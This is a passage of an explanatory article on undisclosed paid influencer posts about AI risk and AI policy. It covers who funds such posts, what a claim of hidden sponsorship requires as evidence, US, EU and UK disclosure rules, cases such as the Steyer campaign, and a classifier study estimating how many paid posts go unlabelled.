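# Undisclosed sponsorship of creator content on AI risk and the evidence for it

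## Who pays creators to talk about AI, and what a claim of hidden sponsorship says

Undisclosed sponsorship of creator content on AI risk is the practice of paying creators to post about the dangers or promise of artificial intelligence without telling their audience that they were paid, or by whom. A creator, also called an influencer, is a person or channel with a following on YouTube, TikTok, X or a similar platform. Political groups with money from AI investors and executives pay creators, and so do nonprofits that warn of catastrophe from AI. Some of these payments are public knowledge, and reporters uncovered others. In some cases, whether anyone was paid is still a guess based on indirect signs.

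Disclosure means telling the audience both that somebody paid for a post and who paid. At the end of a video about where AI progress might lead, the YouTube channel Rational Animations thanks "our friends at ControlAI" for making the film possible and sends viewers to the website of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Viewers who watch to the end learn who supported the channel. A clip labeled only "ad" tells viewers that somebody paid, but not who. The question of who was behind sponsored posts came up in 2026 over a campaign in which influencers reportedly received money to promote American AI and warn about China's. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, relaying a report in WIRED, linked the campaign to the industry-backed nonprofit Build American AI.

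### The parties

Industry-backed groups are political or advocacy groups funded by AI companies, their executives or their investors. For example, the political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million and backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Fortune (2025) reported. AI safety groups, such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), campaign or do research on severe risks from AI. AI companies also hire creators simply to sell products. Indicator found that young creators were paid to promote the study app Jenni on TikTok, and none of the videos it reviewed mentioned the arrangement in their audio or visuals.

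The payer is the person or organisation that originally provides the money. Payers often reach creators through an intermediary, typically a marketing agency such as Urban Legend or Influenceable, which recruits creators and passes on the money or the instructions. Journalists and watchdogs try to trace posts back to the payer. Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group The Midas Project, is one of them.

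In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates but must report its donors. A dark-money group is a politically active nonprofit that need not publish its donors. Money that passes between the two can be partly traced. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in federal election data that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future, a super PAC, by the end of 2025. It is unknown whether any AI company or executive also gave directly to Build American AI. Transformer made a similar point about Public First Action, a group on the other side of the debate that presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" and whose only disclosed donor is the AI company Anthropic.

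Issue advocacy is messaging about a policy question that does not urge a vote for or against a candidate or ballot measure. It includes a post against a bill on chip exports, but not a post asking people to vote out the bill's sponsor. When Build American AI launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future would spend on the 2026 midterm races, while Build American AI, its nonprofit offshoot, would run issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda.

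### Forms of payment and what the creator owes

Here, a sponsorship is a payment to a creator for a particular post, video or segment on an agreed subject, usually due by an agreed date. YouTube uses the word more narrowly. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* reserves it for videos that a company finances and that generally promote its message without building it into the content. Fees can be modest. In NPR's *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs* (2026), Carly Bogie, who recommends songs to about 80,000 followers on TikTok, gave her rate as $150 to $400 per video.

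Political clients tend to ask for more control than brands. Kyle Dulay, a co-founder of the influencer marketplace Collabstr, said in Digiday's *Why the 2026 midterms could mark a turning point for influencers* (2026) that a political brief adds "message discipline, tighter approval" and timing that follows the election calendar. The strictest clients also give creators the argument to make. According to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, the journalist Nick Sortor found that Influenceable had offered $1,000 or more per post and supplied the talking points in an earlier campaign on whether food aid should cover soda.

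Other contracts pay for results. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* recovered Urban Legend's terms for creators from a December 2023 copy of the company's web code. The terms offer fees for "Conversions", meaning actions by the audience such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. A creator on these terms earns nothing if the audience doesn't respond, and so has a reason to write whatever makes people click, even if nobody dictates the wording. The Jenni campaign also paid partly for results, with cash bonuses for videos that went viral.

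A creator grant supports a creator's work or channel, with or without conditions on topic or content. FLI has funded 30 projects through a programme for digital media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A grant recipient must deliver the project, and only the grant agreement can settle whether the funder also sees drafts. A fellowship adds a fixed term, usually with training and the company of other fellows. The Frame Fellowship, which brought experienced creators together for eight weeks and ended with an event in Berkeley, required that 60% of what they published in that time deal with AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe. This condition restricted the subject but left the conclusions to the fellows, though eight weeks among people who worry about extinction may well influence them anyway.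 A residency is looser still, since the host offers a place to work for a while and may require little beyond attendance.

Creators pay nothing for free travel and access, but they risk losing the next invitation. The Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* lists party conventions, White House events and a governor's holiday parties among the events to which influencers are now invited. In June 2023, about a dozen young conservative influencers spent a few days in Fort Worth at an event sponsored by Influenceable. They met a Texas billionaire and a former chair of Donald Trump's campaign, then promoted a film and defended the state's impeached attorney general, Ken Paxton. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that Influenceable recruits such influencers to promote films and political campaigns without disclosing the business relationship.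 Without that reporting, the timing of the trip and the posts would not have shown that they were connected.

Creators who receive a salary or an adviser's fee are not paid by the post. Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has more than 14 million followers on TikTok, said he had received $400,000 for his work for Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California, which had publicly announced him as an adviser. Some organisations publish their own content instead of using outside creators. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours started its own video programme on AI risk in 2025, and ChanaMessinger (2025) reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* that the first long video had 8.9 million views.

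### Five claims in one accusation

Whoever writes that a creator "is secretly paid" makes five claims at once:

1. Money or some other benefit reached the creator.
2. A particular payer was its source.
3. The payer gave it for this content.
4. The payer had a say over the content.
5. Nobody told the audience.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a creator who reviews gadgets posts a video in March arguing that Congress should override state AI laws. A reporter obtains a bank record showing that a marketing agency sent the creator $5,000 that month. The record establishes that money reached the creator, but it doesn't name any of the agency's forty clients, so the payer could be an AI investor or a headphone maker. The creator also published two product reviews in March, and the $5,000 may have been for those. The reporter has no messages about drafts, so can't tell whether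 anyone outside saw the script. Nor can the reporter tell whether viewers were told about a sponsor, because the creator has deleted the video and the reporter has only a reposted clip without the original description, where a sponsorship notice might have appeared. The reporter still lacks the agency's contract with its client, an invoice listing the video, the correspondence about the script and an archived copy of the post, any of which could turn up without the others.

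Creators paid through an intermediary may not know who is funding them. Frank George, an actor who read scripts for a news-related YouTube channel, said that a broker paid him and that he did not know who was funding the work, according to The Next Web. In 2024, US prosecutors alleged that employees of Russian state media had paid nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which in turn paid well-known right-wing influencers who did not know they were producing pro-Russian content. When an intermediary is involved, a creator's honest denial of taking money from a particular funder is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

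Accused creators push back most reasonably on whether they were paid for the specific content in question. In *Conservative Influencers ACCUSED of Being PAID Propagandists*, theofficertatum responded to a viral video that had listed conservative accounts with connections to Urban Legend. The creator argued that earning money from advertising differs from being paid to believe something, and that an accuser needs more than a list of names. This is logically correct. A business relationship with an agency makes payment for a given post more likely, but a sceptic would still want to see which posts the agency paid for.

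How much control a sponsor has over content is also a separate question from whether the creator discloses the sponsorship. Rational Animations named ControlAI as a sponsor and gave it a large say in the script. The channel said openly that one of its writers had worked on the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and that the group had given extensive feedback over several rounds. A sponsor could also ask for nothing in particular and the creator could still never mention the money.

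A sponsor can disclose a payment publicly without the audience learning of it. Steyer's campaign listed its payments to influencers in its official filings, and two creators, Beatrice Gomberg and Kaitlyn Hennessy, used those filings to lodge a complaint that several of the recipients had not disclosed the payments to their followers. The campaign called the complaint baseless, and Steyer replied that it had been transparent about the payments. The complaint and Steyer's reply could both be accurate, because campaign finance reports are public but hardly any viewer of a TikTok video will read one. Credits can also be vague. The description of the YouTube episode *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* mentions a "partnership with the Future of Life Institute" but not whether the institute paid. A missing label is not evidence of payment, since unpaid posts have no label either.

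### Confirmed and inferred funding

Funding is confirmed when there is a contract, a payment record, an official filing, a published grant, or an admission by the payer or the recipient. It is inferred when someone concludes it from indirect signs such as similar wording, close timing, shared contacts or who stands to benefit. Espina's $400,000 is confirmed because he said so himself. A filing confirms the $500,000 from Leading the Future to Build American AI, but it doesn't show that any of the money went on to a particular creator. Similarly, on the safety side, FLI's statement that it has funded 30 projects confirms that the grants exist, but attributing a given video to one of them would still be an inference.

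In January 2026 around a dozen conservative accounts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review advanced chip exports to US adversaries. Model Republic found the same phrases in many of the posts and the same odd typo in two of them, noted that the chipmaker Nvidia stood to lose billions if the bill passed, and asked whether someone had paid for the posts. Similar wording is a reason to suspect coordination, but Model Republic wrote that it did not prove payment, and that talking points might simply have circulated among like-minded people. Neither Nvidia nor the accounts it could reach responded to its request for comment. The bill's sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, went further and accused Nvidia of paying. In a post on X that the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced, he told Nvidia's chief executive that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips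 to Chinese military companies.

Inferences also differ a great deal in strength. In November 2026 Model Republic wrote that over 80 influencers had "likely" received money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. This time it based the inference on tracking links, which record the creator and the campaign that sent a reader to a page. One of the posts was labelled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Urban Legend, the agency that Model Republic believes organised the campaigns, declined to comment. Payment for the other posts is still an inference, so any account of them should keep the word "likely".

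### Paid, sincere, true

None of the five claims is about whether the message is true or whether the creator believes it. Bogie says she takes money only for songs she enjoys and would post about anyway. Espina wrote that "no one buys my opinion" and that it was still fair to pay him for his work. Rational Animations told viewers that the subject had always been important to the channel, as its earlier videos showed. These creators have an interest in saying so, but their statements are plausible, because a sensible payer looks for creators who already agree. The money may then change how often and when they speak more than what they think.

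Sponsored creators also don't always come to share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, whose science channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us, and that he wanted his viewers to encounter a variety of views. Link Lauren, a political influencer who advised Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign, turns down paid posts because a passive viewer might take the message for his real opinion, whether or not it was accurate.

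A message can be false whether or not anyone paid for it. One post against the AI OVERWATCH Act described the bill's sponsors as "a long list of degenerate Democrats", but a Republican had introduced the bill and every cosponsor was a Republican.

When a payment stays hidden, the audience loses a reason to be on guard. Saurav Ghosh, a former enforcement attorney at the Federal Election Commission, told the Los Angeles Times that undisclosed paid posts do not look like ads and so reach people when they are not sceptical. Some payers seem to want the payment hidden. In a New York Times investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, creators said that some political campaigns had asked them to hide that they were being paid.

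## What the law and the platforms require creators to disclose

In the United States, creators have to tell their audience when they are paid to praise an AI app, but usually not when they are paid to argue that Congress should not regulate AI companies. Consumer law covers paid messages about products and election law covers some paid messages about candidates, but most paid messages about AI policy fall under neither. The European Union goes further by requiring labels on paid messages about legislation too.

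### Product endorsements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Its EndorsementGuides explain how the ban applies to paid recommendations. Their central concept is the "material connection", a tie between endorser and seller that could affect how people judge the endorsement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) requires the endorser to disclose such a tie clearly and conspicuously unless the audience would reasonably expect it. The tie is usually payment, but a family relationship can also count.

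Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a sponsorship disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand, and on social media it must be unavoidable. If a video makes its pitch in both pictures and speech, the disclosure must appear in both. Naming the sponsor only on a profile page, or only after a click on "more", is not enough. A platform's own label can also be inadequate if it is small and pale and competes with other text.

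The advertiser, the creator and any agency between them can all be liable. The FTC expects advertisers to tell their endorsers about the rule, check that they follow it and act when they don't. Violating the Guides does not in itself bring a fine, because they are only the commission's interpretation of the law. To act against someone, the FTC has to investigate and conclude that the particular practice was deceptive.

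The Guides barely cover issue advocacy because they define an endorsement as a promotional message for a product. A video opposing a state AI bill may involve no product or seller. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the result as an exception for political messaging.

The Guides' definition of "product" includes a company or a whole industry, so a paid video praising American AI companies could arguably count as an endorsement. The Guides also warn that paid attacks on a competitor's service can be deceptive, which might apply to a chatbot maker that secretly paid for videos disparaging a Chinese rival. Both readings are weak when applied to a policy campaign. The FTC also has limited authority over nonprofits, so a group such as Build American AI would have grounds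 to contest either reading.

### Federal elections

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rule that requires a "paid for by" line on US campaign ads. A political committee must say who paid for any public political advertising it finances. Other spenders must do so mainly when they urge a vote or ask for contributions.

When the FEC extended these disclaimers to the internet, it covered messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, app or advertising platform. Its explanation of the final rule, published in January 2024, left out posts that a committee pays someone to create or share with followers. A creator's video therefore needs a disclaimer if a campaign pays Instagram to show it to more people, as Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) explained, but not if the campaign pays only the creator.

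Political groups know about the gap. In June 2026 an agency called Activate HQ offered to pay Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, for work on videos about rising costs. Boyle asked who was paying and learned that it was Majority Forward, a dark-money group linked to a Democratic super PAC. The agency also told her by email that "disclosure is not required" and that the posts would carry no paid partnership label. Majority Forward told the New York Times that the wording explained the FEC's rules and that it had followed them fully, which is probably right under the FEC's reading of the law.

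In October 2025, Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for stricter campaign finance rules, asked the FEC to close the gap. Its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) proposes changing the definition of public political advertising to include any internet communication "created or promoted for a fee", whoever receives the fee.

Much of the petition is a reply to the FEC's reasoning from 2006, when it first considered whether paid bloggers should label their posts. The commission decided that campaigns already reported such payments and that it would be unfair to ask more of bloggers. Campaign Legal Center answers that campaigns now mostly pay agencies. The Biden and Harris campaign, for example, reported nearly $4 million for "digital consulting" by Village Marketing Agency, which does not appear to publish the names of the influencers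 it works with. This is a strong point, because anyone reading the campaign's reports would see the $4 million but not which posts it bought.

The FEC has not adopted the change. As of August 2026, the commission had lacked a quorum for more than a year, according to a Campaigns & Elections Q&A about California's rules. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Mark Takano have each introduced a disclosure bill, though Takano concedes that campaigns could still hide payments behind layers of vendors.

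The petition would also not cover most hidden payments for content about AI policy. It would apply to super PACs such as Leading the Future because they are political committees. A dark-money group that pays for a video about an AI bill generally isn't a political committee, and if the video doesn't urge viewers to vote a certain way, the group still wouldn't have to tell them it paid.

### California and other states

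California has required labels on some paid political posts since 2023. The law, SB 678, covers anyone paid by a committee, meaning a candidate's campaign or another group that raises or spends money on state or local elections. *Advertisements by a Paid Third-Party Influencer* (2024), a regulation of the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, requires the label when a post supports or opposes a candidate or ballot measure, looks like the speaker's own opinion and appears on an account that the committee doesn't run. The creator must state that the committee paid for the post, in text that an average viewer can easily read or in clearly audible speech. The committee must tell the creator about this duty.

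Until now, the commission could ask a court to order a creator to add the label, but it could not fine creators for leaving it out. Its chair, Adam Silver, told Campaigns & Elections that it could pursue committees only for failing to notify creators of the rule.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter version on 19 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026), the creator and the committee are jointly liable for any fine if the label is missing, and the committee must identify its payments for creators' posts in its campaign reports. The fine can reach $5,000 per violation, and prosecutors can treat a violation as a misdemeanour. Mondaq's *California Expands Liability For Undisclosed Paid Political Influencers* reports that the fines begin on 1 January 2027, after the midterm elections, although some news reports described them as already in force.

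Neither version covers policy messages outside elections. In California, a paid video urging the governor to veto an AI safety bill needs no label, even if a campaign committee pays for it. The video would need one if the same question went to voters as a ballot measure.

Texas adopted a disclosure rule in 2024, after reports of paid posts for Ken Paxton. News organisations disagree on how many states have such rules. An Associated Press report, *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026), counted only California and Texas, while the New York Times counted four states and said their rules apply only to state and local races.

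### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, is much broader. It covers paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum, or a legislative or regulatory process. This includes a sponsored video against a clause of the EU's AI Act, whether a chipmaker or a nonprofit focused on extinction risk paid for it. Each message must carry a label that identifies it as political advertising, names the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and links to a notice with details such as the sums spent. Sponsors, agencies and publishers share these duties, and fines can reach 6% of annual turnover or budget. Unpaid personal opinions are exempt.

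Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply with the regulation, and Google's ban extends to paid political promotions inside YouTube videos. A sponsor willing to be named therefore can't openly buy such a promotion on YouTube in the EU.

The British advertising industry's code, one of several sources of disclosure rules in Britain, requires ads to be obviously recognisable. It treats a creator's post as an ad if the brand paid for it and had control over the content. It exempts material whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. The Advertising Standards Authority applies the code but can't fine anyone, so it relies largely on publishing its rulings and on help from the platforms.

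British consumer law bans hidden paid promotion of products, even if the brand had no control over the content. Since April 2025, the competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A separate election law requires paid digital ads about parties, candidates, office-holders or referendums to name their promoter. That law does not cover a paid video about AI regulation that mentions none of these, and whether the advertising code applies may depend on how much control the payer had over the video.

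### The platforms' own rules

Platforms have their own disclosure rules, which apply whatever the local law requires. YouTube requires creators to tick a box when a video contains paid promotion, and viewers then see a short notice saying so at the start. The notice doesn't name the sponsor, but Instagram's label reads "Paid partnership with" followed by the sponsor's name. X also requires creators to mark paid partnerships. Nichols and Spencer list the main labels in *Defining Online Paid Content*, along with hashtags that creators add themselves, such as #ad. These labels and hashtags all depend on the creator to declare the payment.

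The partner named in a post may be only an intermediary. Foos Gone Wild, a meme account with 3.3 million Instagram followers, posted an interview with Tom Steyer in May 2026, during his campaign for governor. According to LAist's *Can you trust that post about Tom Steyer?*, a republished CalMatters investigation, the post named the video company Flighthouse as a partner at the bottom of its description. The Steyer campaign had hired Flighthouse but would not say how much it had paid.

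TikTok bans paid political advertising, including posts that creators are paid to make, so labeling a post as paid can get it removed. Sander Jennings, an influencer who received $22,000 from Katie Porter's campaign for governor, said that he and the campaign had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments to avoid removal. The New York Times found seven posts for Porter whose disclosures were in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as possibly offensive. Jennings said he didn't know how that had happened, and Porter said the campaign had reviewed its paid posts and complied with the law.

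### The Steyer campaign

Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat, spent more than $215 million of his own money on the 2026 race for governor and lost in the primary. His campaign became the first real test of California's 2023 law. Its filings show that it paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each. Carlos Eduardo Espina received $400,000, by far the largest sum. L.A. TACO's *Tom Steyer Paid Influencers Up To Six Figures For Undisclosed Political Ads* (2026) also reports payments of about $50,000 to Foos Gone Wild and $25,000 to The Shade Room, a celebrity news account.

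The campaign also bought posts in bulk, paying more than $870,000 to an agency, Group Project Digital, whose listing offered creators $10 a video. One creator, Jaz Roche, advertised herself elsewhere as based in Pennsylvania but appeared in pro-Steyer videos on an account that described her as a "so-cal girlypop". Each video had at most 1,100 views. After the first complaint, Roche added disclaimers, and the listing changed to offer $1,000 a month and tell creators to disclose the payment.

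Gomberg and Hennessy, who filed that complaint, supported Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra and said they were not paid to do so. They gathered some of their evidence by emailing creators while posing as another campaign. The state then opened an investigation into a video by Isaiah Washington, who had received $10,000 and did not say so in the post. Steyer's campaign rejected the complaint and said its contracts with outside content firms required disclosure.

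Maggie Reed, who posts political satire, filed a complaint about what the Steyer campaign told its creators. Reed received $5,000 to meet Steyer, later posted a video of the meeting and then deleted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Influencer files complaint against Steyer campaign, alleging violations* (2026) reported that the agreement required Reed to follow all applicable laws but did not mention the duty to label paid posts. Reed also says the agreement barred her from disclosing the payment. The campaign replied that it had paid for the meeting and left it to Reed whether to post anything. However, the campaign's filing listed the $5,000 as digital advertising by Reed's agency, which is hard to reconcile with a payment for a meeting alone.

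By then, Steyer's campaign had filed its own complaint, accusing Reed and another creator, Jay Gonzalez, of making paid posts for Becerra without disclosing the payment. Becerra's campaign denied paying creators for posts, but it employed Gonzalez as a social media strategist. Gonzalez said he had added disclosures to his posts out of caution. Reed said the videos for Becerra were unpaid.

Reports differ on how well Steyer's creators disclosed their payments. Shaka Smith, an influencer with more than 700,000 followers, opened an Instagram video for Steyer with the words "This is an ad" and then said AI should not replace artists. Smith said the campaign had told him a disclaimer was required. The Associated Press found many of the campaign's creators disclosed their payments. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote in User Mag that almost none did so properly at first, and described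 one notice that viewers could see only by clicking "see more". Such a notice would have failed the FTC's test if the video had been for a product.

By September 2026 the state commission had closed one investigation into the campaign and kept another open, according to Infobae's *California estrena la primera ley con sanción real para influencers que ocultan* (2026). The new fines don't apply to any of these posts, because the posts predate them.

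### The Chorus programme

The Chorus case is closer to most hidden sponsorship of content about AI, because the money did not come from a candidate. In August 2025, Lorenz reported in WIRED that Chorus, a liberal nonprofit, was running a Creator Incubator Program with money from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large Democratic-leaning dark-money group. The program reportedly offered influencers up to $8,000 a month. The contracts Lorenz described barred them from disclosing their relationship with Chorus or its funder.

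According to Lorenz, creators in the programme answered that they deserved to be paid for their work. Lorenz argues that this response avoids the question of what the work was. The programme gave creators monthly support rather than buying particular posts, so the case is partly about creator grants. Federal law did not require the creators to tell their followers about such support, so a contract could forbid them from doing so.

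### One video, five payers

Suppose a creator in Ohio receives $5,000 for a three-minute video whose content would be the same whoever paid for it. In the video, the creator shows a chatbot doing a small bakery's accounts, then argues that Congress should override state AI laws so that more businesses can use such tools.

If the chatbot's maker pays, the FTC's Guides apply. The creator must disclose the payment both on screen and in the audio, and the company may be liable if the disclosure is missing. This duty arises from the bakery scene, because without that scene the company could argue that it had paid for a political opinion rather than an endorsement.

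If a candidate for Congress pays for the video because it fits the campaign's positions, the creator can post it without any notice. The candidate doesn't sell the chatbot, so the creator has no tie to a seller to disclose under FTC rules. The FEC's disclaimer requirement doesn't apply either, because the money went to a person and not to a platform. The campaign must report the $5,000, possibly under an agency's name. If the candidate were instead running for the California legislature and the video asked people to vote for them, the creator would have to say that the candidate's committee paid.

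Like a candidate, a super PAC can pay for the video without having to tell viewers that it did, although its reports to the FEC must list its spending and donors. If the FEC adopted Campaign Legal Center's proposal, the video would need a "paid for by" line in either case.

A dark-money group also doesn't have to tell viewers that it paid for a video, and it doesn't have to publish its donors. If the creator urged people to vote for someone, the group would generally have to report the spending to the FEC, but the video could still go out unlabelled.

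A charity may fund the video within the legal limits on lobbying, but it may not fund one that supports a candidate. Federal law doesn't require the charity to tell viewers about the payment. The same rules apply to a charity that pays for the opposite message, such as a video in which the baker worries that AI will escape human control.

US law therefore requires a notice only when a company promotes its own product, the version in which viewers could most easily guess who paid. If the video were about a bill in the European Parliament, the EU would require its label on all five versions.

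### Should the duty be wider?

Supporters of a wider duty to disclose argue that people judge a message partly by who is behind it. Two Democratic members of the FEC made this case when the commission left paid creators out of its rules. In *Statement of Commissioners Ellen L. Weintraub and Shana M. Broussard*, they wrote that the problem was the lack of transparency, not the spread of paid posts. Lorenz argues that campaigns pay creators for access to followers who don't realise they are watching an ad, since a campaign that only wanted a video could post a plainly marked ad.

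Hidden payments may also harm creators who take no money. Larry Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, told Lorenz that such payments make unpaid people less credible because audiences come to suspect everyone. Unpaid creators, whether they worry about AI or like it, have no easy way to prove that they aren't paid. Some creators want stricter rules. In July 2026, Creator Congress, a group for politically minded influencers, introduced a code of conduct that requires members to disclose payments even when the law doesn't.

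Opponents object first on grounds of free speech. A Republican commissioner called the FEC's decision to leave creators out a win for free speech on the internet. This objection is fairly weak for campaign posts, because in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on election ads by eight votes to one, even as it struck down limits on corporate spending. The objection is harder to dismiss for policy messages, because in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the court protected the right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. A label can also change how people receive a message. Silver, the Californian regulator, cited research in which a notice that a campaign ad used AI changed how some voters responded to it. Supporters want sponsorship labels largely because of this effect, so the two sides disagree over whether the state may impose it on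 speech about policy.

Sponsor disclosure and donor disclosure are often confused, but a rule could make a creator say "paid for by Build American AI" without making the group name its donors. That would protect people who fear harassment for their donations, a concern the Supreme Court took seriously in 2021 when it struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists. But viewers may learn very little from a label with an unfamiliar name. The EU addresses this by requiring the name of whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, though that still doesn't reveal every donor.

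The hardest part is defining a paid post. Communications Daily (2023) reported that TechFreedom, a think tank, found the FEC's phrase "promotion for a fee" uncertain, and that the Institute for Free Speech predicted litigation and chilled speech. Nichols and Spencer would define paid posts much more broadly, to include any compensation that influences a message, such as gifts, access and future opportunities. Under that definition, a creator who spent a few weeks at a residency on AI risk might have to label videos about AI for months afterwards. Narrow definitions let some sponsors avoid disclosure. Lorenz writes that campaigns already do this by hiring influencers as "consultants" or paying them "appearance fees".

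Disclosure rules can also burden small creators. Dustin Torreverde, a Californian who has never taken campaign money for posts, told the Associated Press that influencers should be open with their audiences, but that fines and lawyers would be very hard on people like him. Campaign Legal Center suggests exempting small payments. But a threshold per post would have exempted the $10 videos for Steyer, which were part of a campaign worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A threshold based on everything a payer spends on a campaign would work better. California's new law also eases the burden by making the committee share the liability, which gives a campaign with lawyers a reason to check posts by creators who have none.

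## How often paid posts go unlabelled, and what viewers notice

Most studies of hidden advertising find that creators leave a majority of their paid posts for consumer brands unlabelled. The best-known estimate is 96%. All these figures involve some guesswork, because neither brands nor creators publish lists of the paid posts they failed to label. There seems to be no published figure for posts about AI policy, and the methods researchers use for brands would work badly for those posts.

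### How the Twitter study worked

The 96% comes from *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, Marketing Science, 2025), which covers Twitter, now X, from 2014 to 2021. The researchers chose 268 brands, each with more than 500,000 followers and at least ten openly sponsored posts in 2021, and downloaded all posts that mentioned the brands' accounts. About 773,000 of these posts had a label such as #ad or #sponsored, and 100.7 million had none. The unlabelled posts included both hidden ads and posts that nobody had paid for, and the researchers wanted to know how many were hidden ads.

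The researchers used a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from examples people have already sorted. Ideally, they would have trained it on unlabelled posts known to be either paid or unpaid. No such collection exists, so they had to find substitutes.

The researchers used the labelled ads with the labels removed as examples of hidden ads. This assumes that hidden and declared ads use the same language. They consider that reasonable because brands often dictate phrases and links, and because enforcement was so weak that nobody had much reason to disguise an ad.

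Finding examples of unpaid posts was harder. The researchers listed the 20 most common word pairs in unlabelled posts, such as "last night" and "feel like", and the 20 most common in labelled ads, such as "use code" and "limited edition". They treated a post as unpaid if it contained at least one pair from the first list and none from the second. About 3.8 million posts qualified. This step depends on hidden ads being a minority of unlabelled posts, so that their most common word pairs come from ordinary conversation.

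The researchers then deleted the listed word pairs so that the classifier had to learn from the rest of the text. They trained it on equal numbers of ads and posts presumed to be unpaid, keeping a fifth of the examples for testing. In the test, the classifier recognised 89.2% of the ads and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the posts presumed to be unpaid.

When the researchers ran the classifier on the remaining 97 million unlabelled posts, it flagged 24%. Some of those were false positives, and it missed some hidden ads, so they corrected for both errors. If *s* is the true share of hidden ads, the classifier should flag 0.892 × *s* + 0.082 × (1 − *s*) of the posts. Setting this equal to 0.24 gives an *s* of just under 20%. Adding back the 3.8 million posts presumed unpaid lowers the share to 18.8% of all unlabelled posts, or about 19 million hidden ads. Only 773,000 ads were declared, so hidden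 ads made up 96% of all paid posts.

### What false positives do to the figure

The study had about 77 labelled ads for every 10,000 unlabelled posts. If nobody had paid for any of those 10,000 posts, a classifier that wrongly flags 8.2% of unpaid posts would still flag 820 of them. A researcher who counted all 820 as hidden ads would report that 91% of paid posts (820 of 897) go unlabelled, when the true figure was zero.

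The correction prevents this mistake only if 8.2% is the right error rate. The researchers measured that rate on posts they had picked for their chatty language. Other unpaid posts may look more like ads, for example when a shopper excitedly shares a discount. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their estimate too high. The table shows how much the estimate changes when only the share of unpaid posts that the classifier wrongly flags is varied.

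| Unpaid posts wrongly flagged | Hidden ads per 10,000 unlabelled posts | Share of paid posts without a label |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2% (as measured) | 1,951 | 96% |
| 15% | 1,213 | 94% |
| 20% | 578 | 88% |
| 23% | 151 | 66% |
| 24% | 0 | 0% |

As the assumed error rate rises, the estimate changes little at first, because declared ads are so rare that even a few hundred undeclared ones outnumber them. It falls sharply as the error rate approaches 24%, the share of posts the classifier flagged. The finding that most paid posts lacked a label would therefore hold if the true error rate were twice the measured one, but not if it were three times as high.

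To guard against this problem, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They trained another classifier in the same way, but used a random selection of unlabelled posts as its "unpaid" examples. Some of these were presumably hidden ads, so the classifier learned to treat some advertising language as unpaid, which made it less likely to flag posts. It flagged only 3.4% of unlabelled posts, but that still amounts to about 3.4 million hidden ads, or 82% of all paid posts.

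This bound avoids the bias from picking unusually chatty examples, but unpaid posts that resemble ads can still inflate it. In the example above, 3.4% is 340 posts out of 10,000. If 300 of those were false positives, only 40 hidden ads would remain beside the 77 declared ones, and the unlabelled share would be 34%. An earlier working paper, Ershov, He and Seiler (2023), reports that this classifier made more errors than the main one but doesn't give the error rates. The correction described earlier can't estimate the number of false positives either, because it requires a set of posts known to be unpaid.

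The researchers also had ChatGPT judge 50,000 unlabelled posts and trained a second classifier on its answers, which produced an even higher figure, 97.4%. The two classifiers agreed on about 69% of posts, but they would have agreed on 55% if they had flagged posts at random at the same rates. ChatGPT also could not know who had been paid and could only judge whether a post sounded like an ad. In another check, the main classifier flagged about a third of very positive posts and under 5% of very negative ones. Paid promotion would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would happy customers.

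Most paid posts for these brands therefore probably had no label, but the exact figure of 96% is less certain. The method also can't identify individual offenders, because by the study's own error rates, more than a quarter of the posts it flagged were unpaid.

### The European sweep and other counts

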